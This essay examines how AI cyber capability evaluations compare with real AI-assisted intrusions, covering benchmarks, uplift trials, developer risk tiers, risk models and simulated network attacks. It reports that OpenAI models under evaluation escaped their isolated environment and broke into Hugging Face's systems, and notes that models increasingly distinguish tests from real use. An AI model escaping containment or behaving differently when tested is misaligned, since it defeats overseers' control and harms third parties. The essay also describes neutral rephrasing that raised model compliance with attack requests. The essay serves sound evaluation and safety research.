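# Checking AI cyber capability evaluations against real AI-assisted intrusions

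## What capability evaluations claim and what an incident can confirm

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, or help a person do it. In cybersecurity, that means attacking computer systems. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. The results help developers decide who may use a model and which requests it should refuse.

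Since 2025 there has also been a public record of AI-assisted intrusions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. It also cautioned that performance in controlled settings gives only limited insight into what a model could do in a real attack. Researchers can now compare test results with the record of intrusions to see whether the tests predicted what attackers did. How much this comparison can establish depends on what a test result claims and what a real incident can confirm.

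### Forms of evaluation

Most cyber tests that require a model to act share four parts, which *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* lists as a sandboxed target, starting information, tools and a grader. The target is a deliberately vulnerable system, sealed off from the outside. The starting information sets the difficulty. A model that gets only the source code must find the flaw, like an attacker hunting for a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. If the model also gets a description of the flaw, or the patch that fixes it, its task is easier, like that of an attacker targeting machines that still lack the patch. The model uses the tools through a harness, software that lets it run commands, track results and try again. The grader is usually a program that checks the outcome but not the method.

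An evaluation score measures a model and its harness together. On CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, GPT-4o scored about 13% with one harness and 2.5% with another.

The simplest tests are question sets, which only require the model to answer. CyberSOCEval, for instance, tests whether a model can interpret logs of how malicious software behaved on an isolated machine. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a target to find a secret string. Cybench, a well-known collection, has 40 of these challenges from four professional-level competitions, where the fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and 25 hours to solve them. Results in this format are uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest in 2025 but solved nothing in a professional one. Other tests use flaws from real software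 and give partial credit. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and records how far a model gets between reaching the faulty code and taking control of the program.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a multi-step attack. The UK AI Security Institute built two, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on both. Each time the testers multiplied the computing power allowed during an attempt by the same factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount, and it had not levelled off. A range score therefore depends on how much computing power the testers allowed. The institute's researchers warned against treating any one benchmark result as a precise measure of capability, according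 to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Human uplift trials measure how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, and the natural way to estimate this is a randomised experiment. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one run at the research organisation RAND for the UK institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted a series of security challenges, half with AI models from 2025 and half without. On the easiest attack chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically trained participants. Most of the estimates for completing a whole attack were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. Half of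 the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request at some point, so the trial measured the models with some of their safeguards in place.

### From results to safeguards

Developers turn such results into decisions through risk tiers. A model reaches OpenAI's highest tier for cyber capability, "Critical", if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish, against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached this tier. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because those published flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by human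 experts, it also compromised a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the general release on 3 September.

Anthropic uses two tiers for cyber capability. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still needs human input for a large operation. A Tier 2 model conducts operations completely on its own and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model in Tier 1 but describes it as "getting closer to Tier 2". Anthropic still added safeguards. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has filters that block many cyber requests and, on most interfaces, pass them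 to an older model. The version with looser restrictions is for vetted organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the same division for the successor.

Deciding which tier a test result puts a model in is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a separate document on catastrophic risks, has four capability thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. The company concedes in it that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a single critical cyber level, at which a model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google sets "alert thresholds" below that level to get a warning before a model reaches it. The framework also lists the past frequency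 and severity of related events among the factors Google may consider when judging the risk that remains after safeguards, which gives real incidents a formal place in the decision.

### Claims and the events that bear on them

People often treat several claims about AI cyber capability as one, though they need different evidence. The most modest is that a model can do a task. Claude Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench with its safeguards off, which shows that it can do so under those conditions, unless the grader was at fault. If an operator got the same model to do comparable work in an intrusion against a defended system, that would show that it can also do so outside the evaluation. If the model failed during an intrusion, that would be only weak evidence against the claim, since the operator may have had a poor harness or run into refusals.

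A claim that a model falls below a threshold is easier to refute, because one good counterexample is enough. If investigators showed that Mythos 5.1 had run an entire operation alone and invented new methods in the process, its Tier 1 placement would have been wrong. Such claims depend on how well testers draw out what a model can do, and Bengio and colleagues list poor elicitation among the reasons evaluations can understate danger. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Even a clear incident might not settle which tier a model belongs in, because Anthropic's Tier 2 requires both full autonomy and novelty, and an attack could easily show only one of these.

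Some evaluations claim that a model is more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic tested three models on finding flaws in open-source software and building exploits for them. Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade on 17 targets, against 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Claude Opus 5. The three models were about equally good at finding flaws, with some success in 78.7%, 80.0% and 79.4% of trials respectively, so the newer model's advantage was in building exploits. A single intrusion can hardly test a comparison like this. Testing it would require several cases in which similar operators used each model against similar targets, and even then, operators' improvement with practice could be mistaken for a difference between models.

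The claim that matters most to the public is that attackers will gain from a model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that a dangerous capability evaluation should measure how much a model adds to what a particular actor can do with the tools they already have. An intrusion shows that an attacker used AI, but to show a gain, investigators also need some idea of what the same attacker would have managed without it. They might get this from the attacker's earlier operations or from evidence that the attacker lacked the necessary skills. Counting attacks is not enough, because a rise in observed attacks could come from AI assistance or from better detection, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

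Findings about uplift also go out of date quickly. Within months of the end of the original trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reran the RAND challenges with two newer models and Claude Code, a harness that lets a model act on a computer. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. An intrusion from the summer of 2026 would therefore provide very little evidence about whether the trial's findings on 2025 chatbots were correct.

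### Calibration and predictive validity

Strictly speaking, calibration is a property of stated probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among the events they gave a probability *p*, a fraction close to *p* happen. If ten events each received 70%, about seven should happen. The count will vary by chance. Even if the events are independent and 70% is the true probability, exactly seven happen only about 27% of the time, and six or eight are not much less likely. Ten forecasts can therefore reveal gross overconfidence but not a slight bias, and a single forecast reveals almost nothing, because a 70% event should fail to happen three times in ten.

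Published cyber evaluations rarely contain probabilities that can be checked in this way. OpenAI's statement that Astra "can" do certain things with the right tools and access doesn't give the probability that somebody will use it in a successful attack within a year. In discussions of evaluations, calibration therefore usually has a looser meaning, the agreement between what an evaluation led people to expect and what then happened. But readers can expect different things from the same result. One reader of the RAND trial might have concluded that a chatbot would seldom enable a beginner to complete a whole attack, while another might have focused on the 18 points and expected many beginner attackers. The same incidents would then fit one reader's expectations and contradict the other's.

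Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a later outcome outside the test. An entrance exam has it if applicants with higher marks go on to earn better grades. To estimate it, a researcher needs many scores and, for each, an outcome measured in the same way. Cyber evaluations produce many scores, but there is no agreed count of successful intrusions per model to compare them with. Harm also depends on more than capability, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) states that the benchmarks "do not estimate real-world autonomous cyber risk". A test with predictive validity can still be poorly calibrated, in a loose sense, if it ranks models correctly by their usefulness to attackers but leads people to underestimate all of them.

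AI developers act on evaluation scores before they can see the outcome, much as schools reject applicants and never learn how they would have done. Anthropic added filters to Fable 5.1 because the underlying model scored high. The filters fired so consistently on Anthropic's cyber tests that it expects Fable 5.1 to perform almost exactly like the older Claude Opus 4.8 on such work. If attackers achieve little with Fable 5.1, that is not evidence against the underlying model's high scores.

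### Missed dangers and false alarms

An intrusion can expose a danger that the tests missed, but the absence of known intrusions does not show that a warning was false. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer warns that its model could carry out a certain kind of attack. Assume that if the warning is right, there is a 30% chance that someone uses the model this way within a year, and a one-in-three chance that such a case becomes public with the model's part in it identified. A correct warning then has only a 10% chance of public confirmation in that year. The chance of seeing no public case is 90% if the warning is right and 100% if it is wrong, so someone who was initially 50% confident in the warning should still be about 47% confident after a year without one (0.9 ÷ 1.9). A well-documented case would have made that person nearly certain that the warning was right.

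A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence about what models can do. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in the real world. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The February statement was accurate about what people had reported, and Bengio and colleagues had also relied on other evidence, chiefly the trouble that models had with long attack sequences in research settings.

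The absence of reported incidents would be stronger evidence about a model's capabilities if capable attackers had had open access to it for a long time and defenders were well placed to recognise its use. Restricted access and strong filters prevent such open access, and it is doubtful that defenders are well placed, since the cases that become public are a skewed sample of those that occur.

### Reconstructing an incident

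Someone has to reconstruct an intrusion before it can serve as ground truth, the record of real events used to check a test's implications. They have to work out from the traces who or what took each step, in what order and with what result. The traces come mainly from three sources, and each leaves out something important.

The company that provides the model may hold the operator's prompts, the model's replies and the commands the model issued. These logs are the best evidence of how a person and a model divided the work. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that a threat actor had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, and logs like these are the natural basis for such a figure. But a provider can see little of what its model's commands did inside the victim's network, and nothing of the work the operator did with a rival's model.

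The victim's forensic records show what the attacker reached and took. These records can be very large. Hugging Face had to piece together more than 17,000 logged events after the July intrusion, and CSIS relays the company's account that AI cut the work from days to hours. The records alone may not show which model the attacker used, or whether a person or a program entered a given command. Files left on attackers' servers, such as scripts, notes and saved AI sessions, can provide this information. Investigators obtain these files mostly because attackers are careless, so they tend to be incomplete, and an attacker can delete or fake them.

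To compare an incident with an evaluation, investigators most need to know the model version, the harness, whether safeguards were on, how often a human stepped in and how well defended the target was. Without the version, they can't tell which system card (the developer's published report on a model's safety tests) applies to the incident. Siddik treats facts that come only from organisations involved in an incident as preliminary until someone independent corroborates them, and much of the public record consists of such facts. In May 2026 Aguirre and colleagues recommended that AI companies and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity.

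## Why a capability score is not a forecast of misuse

A high score on a cyber evaluation shows that a model can do something harmful under test conditions. But circumstances outside the test largely determine how often attackers will use it that way and how much damage they will do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argued that researchers had neglected those circumstances and often presented benchmark success as direct evidence of risk.

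### Hazard, frequency and consequence

The argument starts from ordinary risk analysis, in which an analyst identifies a hazard (something that could go wrong), then estimates how often it will happen and what the consequences will be when it does. Benchmark developers identify a hazard when they choose a capability to test. For instance, a model that can find software flaws could find them for a criminal. The score then covers part of the frequency estimate, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. Even this part is uncertain, because the test task only approximates what an attacker would want done, and an attacker might build a better harness than the testers did.

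The frequency of misuse also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda name four factors that drive adoption. The first is cost, because criminals who want money will switch to AI if it makes their existing operations much cheaper. The second is scale, since both criminals and states want to attack many victims at once without hiring more people. The third is accessibility, which matters to inexperienced opportunists, who need tools that require no experience. The fourth is evasion, as attackers prefer a tool that evades existing defences at least as well as their current methods.

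The consequences depend on who adopts the tool, because a skilled group that wants to cause destruction will do more harm with it than an amateur. They also depend on whether AI makes possible a new kind of attack that defenders are not equipped to stop, and on whether the tool enables attacks by people who previously lacked the skill.

A model can do well on a hard benchmark and badly on these factors. A group that already employs someone who can solve a difficult puzzle gains little from a model that can solve it too, while a model that handles only routine work might save the group most of its wage bill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore want evaluations to report costs. They cite an analysis by the research organisation METR, which found that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do.

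### Phishing after ChatGPT

The main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to obtain passwords, data or money. Studies had shown that language models could write effective lures, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the public a capable model. Based on the four adoption factors, phishing gangs should have been keen to use it. Yet the FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop. It attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. Its counts then stayed roughly stable.

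Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the email was never what limited attackers, since losing a source of free domains had such a large effect. Researchers may also have tested the wrong skill. The computer scientist Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology.

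The example is weaker evidence than it appears. A count of attacks measures volume, whereas a better lure would raise the share of recipients who fall for it. The Freenom closure also came only months after ChatGPT's release and could have hidden a modest rise. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same group counted 1,130,393 attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the 274,681 in the same quarter of 2020. That comparison starts more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so the increase does not isolate the effect of AI.

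Lukošiūtė and Swanda also draw on the history of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. A 2013 paper that helped start the field has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case of an attacker using the mathematical technique to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

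### One hundred requests for help

To show how their framework would change a conclusion, Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three models as assistants to an attacker. They wrote 100 requests based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Each request had two versions, one stating the malicious intent and one asking for specific technical help in neutral language. A program graded the answers to the neutral version, either by checking for expected text or by running the model's code in isolation.

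| Model | Complied when told the intent | Complied with neutral request | Correct answers to neutral request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 90% | 33% |

On an existing set of openly criminal requests, the same models complied only 8% to 34% of the time. Tests that use such blatant requests can therefore overstate how well refusals prevent misuse.

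Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the models' risk to be moderate, though compliance and accuracy alone might have suggested a serious one. They reasoned that an assistant that answers questions saves an attacker some time but doesn't greatly cut costs or multiply the number of victims, and that it speeds up known techniques without creating new ones. Its user still needs technical knowledge, so it brings in few new attackers.

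This verdict rests on less evidence than the scores do. The researchers measured accuracy but judged adoption and impact by argument, without data on what attackers were doing or a comparison group working without AI. The 100 requests also didn't cover initial access or lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others).

### What the intrusions changed

The phishing figures and the 100-request test are now dated, since both concern models that mostly answered questions. At the time, agents, which are models that act through a harness, still required custom software and great skill to set up. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that they would be more worried if this stopped being a bottleneck, because attackers might then adopt agents more widely. They also wrote that automation could save labour in ransomware operations.

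Jackson and colleagues summarise two relevant cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. A criminal with limited technical skills used a coding agent, which comes with its own harness, to extort 17 organisations in about a month, demanding up to $500,000. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out most of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. The first case suggests that AI had become accessible enough to let more people carry out attacks, and the second that capable groups had adopted it for large operations. But according to Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, AI had mainly accelerated or scaled up existing methods of attack.

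The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 do not fit the framework as easily, because no criminal decided to adopt them. How often such break-ins happen depends on how often developers run capable models in environments the models can escape, and none of the four adoption factors covers that.

The intrusions made the verdict of moderate risk obsolete, but they support the claim that adoption and impact matter. They are a weak test of the framework itself, because Lukošiūtė and Swanda attached no probabilities to their factors and could have used the same list to explain a year without serious intrusions just as well.

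### Attempts to put numbers on the rest

Swanda later joined a larger group that tried to supply such numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. In simplified form, each calculates

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

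They first estimated these quantities for a world without useful AI. They then asked how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the group used language models prompted to act as experts. A simulation combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

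With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools would cause friction for these attackers and might mislead them. Part of the fall probably came from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. The espionage result fits poorly with the campaign Anthropic had reported a month earlier, although one campaign cannot show whether total risk went up. For the scenario that both groups assessed, human experts predicted far larger increases than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times as large.

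Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against reading them as a forecast. They acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connects a benchmark score to a change in any of the four quantities, so they have to rely on expert opinion. Their baseline requires the number of attackers, how often they try and how often they fail. This data is hard to get because attackers reveal little, mostly about their successes, and victims can report only the attacks they detect. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), suggests a rough check in which builders review their risk model if it predicts ten times the damage but yearly loss figures show no effect.

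Jackson and colleagues object that most of the thresholds AI companies use to decide on safeguards are yes-or-no cut-offs with no probabilities attached, and that words such as "meaningful" and "significant" are open to interpretation. Many companies also compare a new model with earlier AI models instead of with what attackers could do without AI, so each release can seem to add little risk while the total risk grows.

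They propose using Bayesian networks. Each node in such a network is a variable with several possible states, and arrows show which variables influence which. Each node has a table of probabilities for its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When new evidence fixes the state of one node, the network recalculates the probabilities for the others.

A very small network for phishing shows why a capability score alone is not enough to forecast misuse. In a study that Jackson and colleagues cite, a largely automated AI system achieved a click rate of 54%, against 12% for conventional phishing. Suppose that those rates hold for messages that reach an inbox, that filters let through 10% of all phishing messages, and that attackers use AI for 5% of the messages they send. About 14 of every 1,000 messages sent then lead to a click, since 0.10 × (0.05 × 0.54 + 0.95 × 0.12) ≈ 0.014.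 If attackers come to use AI for half their messages, the figure rises to 33. If defenders then improve their filters so that only 4% get through, it falls to 13. The AI system is equally good at writing lures in all three cases. The network can also be used to calculate the chance that a click came from an AI-written message, which is 19% in the first case.

A realistic network would need much more information. For attackers, Jackson and colleagues list capability tests, attempts to get around safeguards, threat intelligence, past attack volumes, black-market prices for malicious AI services, and studies of how much AI helps people at different skill levels. For defenders, they want to know how far detection rates drop against AI-written content and what better defences cost to install. Where data is missing, experts would supply estimates, weighted by their confidence. Some of the available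 data is also biased, because security companies may exaggerate a threat to sell protection against it.

Jackson and colleagues built only toy networks, and they concede that no standard method yet exists for turning an evaluation result into a probability. They suggest testing predictive validity by giving a network the information available before the two 2025 intrusions and checking whether it predicts them. Even a good result would need careful interpretation, because anyone who builds a network now already knows what happened.

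### Distance to harm

CSIS, a Washington think tank, offers a simpler account without probabilities. It describes a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder made of the actor's skills, money, tools and access. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, regardless of how bad it would be. A state starts with most of the ladder built and a novice with very little. AI adds rungs, and the remaining gap is the actor's distance to harm. The same model can therefore bring an expert to the gate but leave a novice well short of it.

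To measure this distance, an evaluator has to specify the harmful outcome and the actor, and find out what that actor already has. The evaluator then has to work out which bottleneck the model weakens, how much it changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required, and which human or physical obstacles remain. CSIS recommends testing novices, experts, organisations and states with and without the model. A randomised trial can make this comparison for novices, but Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic one with elite state hackers attacking espionage targets.

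CSIS also wants evaluators to ask whether the same capability helps defenders. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested models on attack and repair in five non-public software environments. Models scored higher on repair in two and higher on attack in three, so the answer may depend on the software.

Distance to harm indicates which actors could carry out an attack, but not how many will want to. The capabilities that would-be attackers lack in cyberspace are mostly digital, whereas biological and nuclear attacks also require physical materials. CSIS thinks this is why threats have materialised faster in cyberspace. As AI supplies more of the missing capabilities, forecasts of misuse depend more on willingness and opportunity, which capability tests do not measure.

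### Errors in both directions

Scores can also overstate capability itself. Bengio and colleagues note that this happens when the test material was in a model's training data. Heldt and colleagues raise the same concern about public collections of software flaws, because a model may have been trained on the published advisory, the exploit and the fix. Their non-public tests included flaws that were still unpatched. Access to source code can inflate results too, because success at analysing code doesn't reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

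Other features of a test can make it understate the danger. An agent may fail an entire task because of one step that a person could easily do for it, and in a real intrusion a person might be there to do it. Bengio and colleagues also report that outside researchers, using better harnesses, have drawn more cyber capability from some models than pre-release tests found. There is no reason to expect errors in the two directions to cancel out. The same test could overstate what a model can do alone against an unfamiliar target and understate what it can do with a competent person's help.

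It is hard to correct the scores using reports from the field, because these seldom establish that AI caused a trend. Bengio and colleagues compared trends in several kinds of threat between 2024 and 2025 with the evidence of AI use. They judged that AI had very likely contributed to the increase in phishing and deepfakes, since AI is clearly capable of both and several sources described multiple attackers using it. They were more cautious about data theft. One security company had found that ten major ransomware families stole 92.7% more data, but AI's contribution appeared limited and probably secondary to other factors.

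To attribute a trend to AI, an analyst would have to separate AI's effect from that of changes in criminal markets and defences. The Freenom closure shows how much an event unrelated to AI can change the figures. AI companies' records of banned accounts give a closer view of who uses their models and for what, but they don't isolate AI's effect either.

### Incomplete or uninformative?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda write that measuring capabilities alone "cannot tell you about the risks they pose", but they also accept that strong benchmark performance makes misuse more likely. In the formula used by Murray and colleagues, a higher probability of success likewise raises expected harm if nothing else changes. A score would be uninformative only if it had no bearing on success outside the test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework therefore supports the weaker claim that a score cannot determine the level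 of risk, because the other quantities are so uncertain. Developers of newer tests take a similar view. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which describes a set of simulated attacks, calls tests of isolated skills useful but says they do not fully capture when those skills begin to add up to a realistic compromise.

One defence of evaluations is that a model cannot help an attacker do something it is unable to do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model's results on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, describes strong performance as "necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world offensive uplift". On this view, low scores are more informative than high ones. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a test that shows the model which piece of code contains the flaw. Failing this test is informative because real attacks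 come with no such hint and are therefore harder, but passing it proves little about them.

The reply holds only if the test measures the ability an attacker needs. A model that fails every capture-the-flag challenge might still write excellent phishing messages, and Murray and colleagues admit that neither of their benchmarks tests social engineering. A low score is also less reassuring if a person could have helped the model past the step where it failed, or if the testers used a weak harness.

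A second reply is that capability is a leading indicator. Lukošiūtė and Swanda raise the objection themselves that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will take up, so broad testing serves as an early warning. They answer that researchers have limited time and should prioritize the capabilities most likely to cause harm. That is a reason to choose tests carefully, but it does not make early warning less valuable.

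Developers who set capability thresholds rely on the same idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes evaluations meant to show when a system is approaching a dangerous level, so that safeguards can be ready. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors also matter, but points out that capability is easier to evaluate than risk. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also says that capability thresholds should be the main basis for decisions, and that developers should agree on them before testing to avoid arguing over the limit once they have the results.

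An evaluation is useful as an early warning only if it leaves enough time to prepare safeguards. Within months of the RAND trial, in which almost nobody completed the harder attack chains, newer models solved all of them. A developer who waited for one generation of models to pass before preparing safeguards for the next would have had very little time. Measuring how much warning evaluations gave before the known intrusions requires comparing the dates case by case.

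## Tests modelled on past attacks and simulated networks

Some evaluators have tried to make their tests more like real intrusions. Google DeepMind chose its tasks by studying how past attackers worked. Other researchers built whole networks for a model to attack, including a copy of one that was breached in a well-known attack. These tests are closer to real attacks than isolated puzzles are, but they still leave out much of what an attacker faces.

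### From recorded attacks to test tasks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The records came from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which had tracked how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Google's Gemini models. The paper lists examples without their outcomes, and most are requests for help with small parts of an attack, such as researching a published software flaw, inventing a company profile or making a fraudulent email more persuasive.

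The researchers combined these records with a public list of major incidents and with reports from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches. They kept the kinds of attack that were common, could do serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. This left seven typical attack chains:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a target with traffic
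- interception of traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which targets a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks

These categories overlap, and one of the researchers' examples of phishing is a ransomware attack. Their third criterion also limits what the test can discover. If they wrongly assumed that AI would not help with some kind of attack, they would have left it out of the test, and the scores could not have revealed the mistake.

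The framework divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to the final theft or damage. Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill. They analysed Mandiant's reports and also asked ten offensive security experts at Google about thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 breach of Equifax. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

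Weaponization, the preparation of malicious software and other tools, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Installation, in which the attacker secures a lasting foothold, averaged only about 3%. A model that eliminated the work of weaponization would therefore save the average attacker about a third of the resources, far more than one that did the same for installation. The researchers wanted to test the stages that take the most resources for this reason.

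The estimates are rough, however. The average cost of the final stage was $525,000 with the SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it. The imagined attacker was also a professional at Google. A novice would probably find other stages difficult, so the same analysis done for a novice could point to different tests.

The researchers chose 50 capture-the-flag challenges that matched the bottlenecks. The challenges came from the security company Pattern Labs, which had not published them, so a model was unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Some involved finding and exploiting a flaw in a single service or machine, and others avoiding detection or reaching a goal in a simulated network. The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, could enter up to 30 commands per challenge.

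The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% on developing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. If each challenge counts towards only one skill, these percentages correspond to 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. One more success in reconnaissance would have doubled that score, so the ranking of skills is uncertain. The model often failed because it made simple errors in its commands or kept trying small variations of a generic approach.

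Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that current AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. They added that evaluations often neglected evasion, where the model had done comparatively well. The framework is meant to estimate how much a model reduces the resources an attacker needs at each stage, but solve rates measure this only indirectly. A model might save an expert days of work on a challenge it fails to solve, or only minutes on one it solves.

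The researchers used past incidents to design the test but not to check its predictions. The recorded attempts helped them choose realistic tasks, which gives the test what psychologists call content validity. An exam has content validity if its questions cover the syllabus, even if its marks predict little. To establish predictive validity, the researchers would have needed data on attacks that took place after the test, including which stages AI had made cheaper. Comparing the scores with the original 12,000 attempts would be circular, because those attempts had already influenced the choice of tasks.

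The challenges also gave the model a goal and a description of the environment, whereas a real attacker often has to find out what is there. Unlike a real attacker, the model lost nothing by failing. But it was limited to 30 commands, which is stricter than anything most attackers face and could have hidden some of its ability.

### A replica of the Equifax breach

In 2017, attackers broke into Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, through a software flaw that had been public for two months. They took sensitive personal data from 48 databases. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, rebuilt a small version of this network to test whether language models could carry out a similar attack on their own. They used public accounts of the breach to reproduce the original flaw, the web servers the attackers had entered through and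 the databases behind them.

The replica belongs to a collection of 40 simulated networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. Singer and colleagues designed ten by hand, based on earlier research and reports of real attacks, and generated the other 30 by algorithm. They describe the collection as a best effort at realism, because companies rarely publish details of their networks. The networks contain only known types of weakness and have no defenders.

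The lack of defenders in the Equifax replica partly matches the real breach. Singer and colleagues note that nobody at Equifax was actively monitoring the rules meant to detect data theft. But the replica would be a poor guide to attacks on a company with an alert security team.

Most of the experiments used Incalmo, a toolkit that lets the model decide in general terms what to do next while ready-made software carries out the details. Without it, the model has to write the individual commands. In the first version of the study, which Anthropic summarised, the researchers tested six models on ten networks. With the toolkit, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, they failed almost completely, and only one model extracted a single file. All six models had at least partial success on the Equifax replica with the toolkit.

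For a later version, Singer and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 on all 40 networks, with five attempts per network and a limit of 75 minutes per attempt. The model reached at least one valuable target in at least one attempt on 37 networks with Incalmo and on 3 without it. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15. With Incalmo, the model reached at least one valuable target in all five attempts on 28 networks. It reached every valuable target on only 9, even counting targets reached in any of the five attempts.

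The toolkit seems to have mattered more than the model. On a subset of ten networks, small models with Incalmo did better than large models without it. When the researchers removed the toolkit's high-level commands, none of ten models succeeded on any of those networks. In another experiment, they replaced all the ready-made components with ones run by Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the system failed on all three networks they tried. The result of 37 out of 40 therefore largely reflects the software around the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of this software with the test scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need additional tools to threaten real networks.

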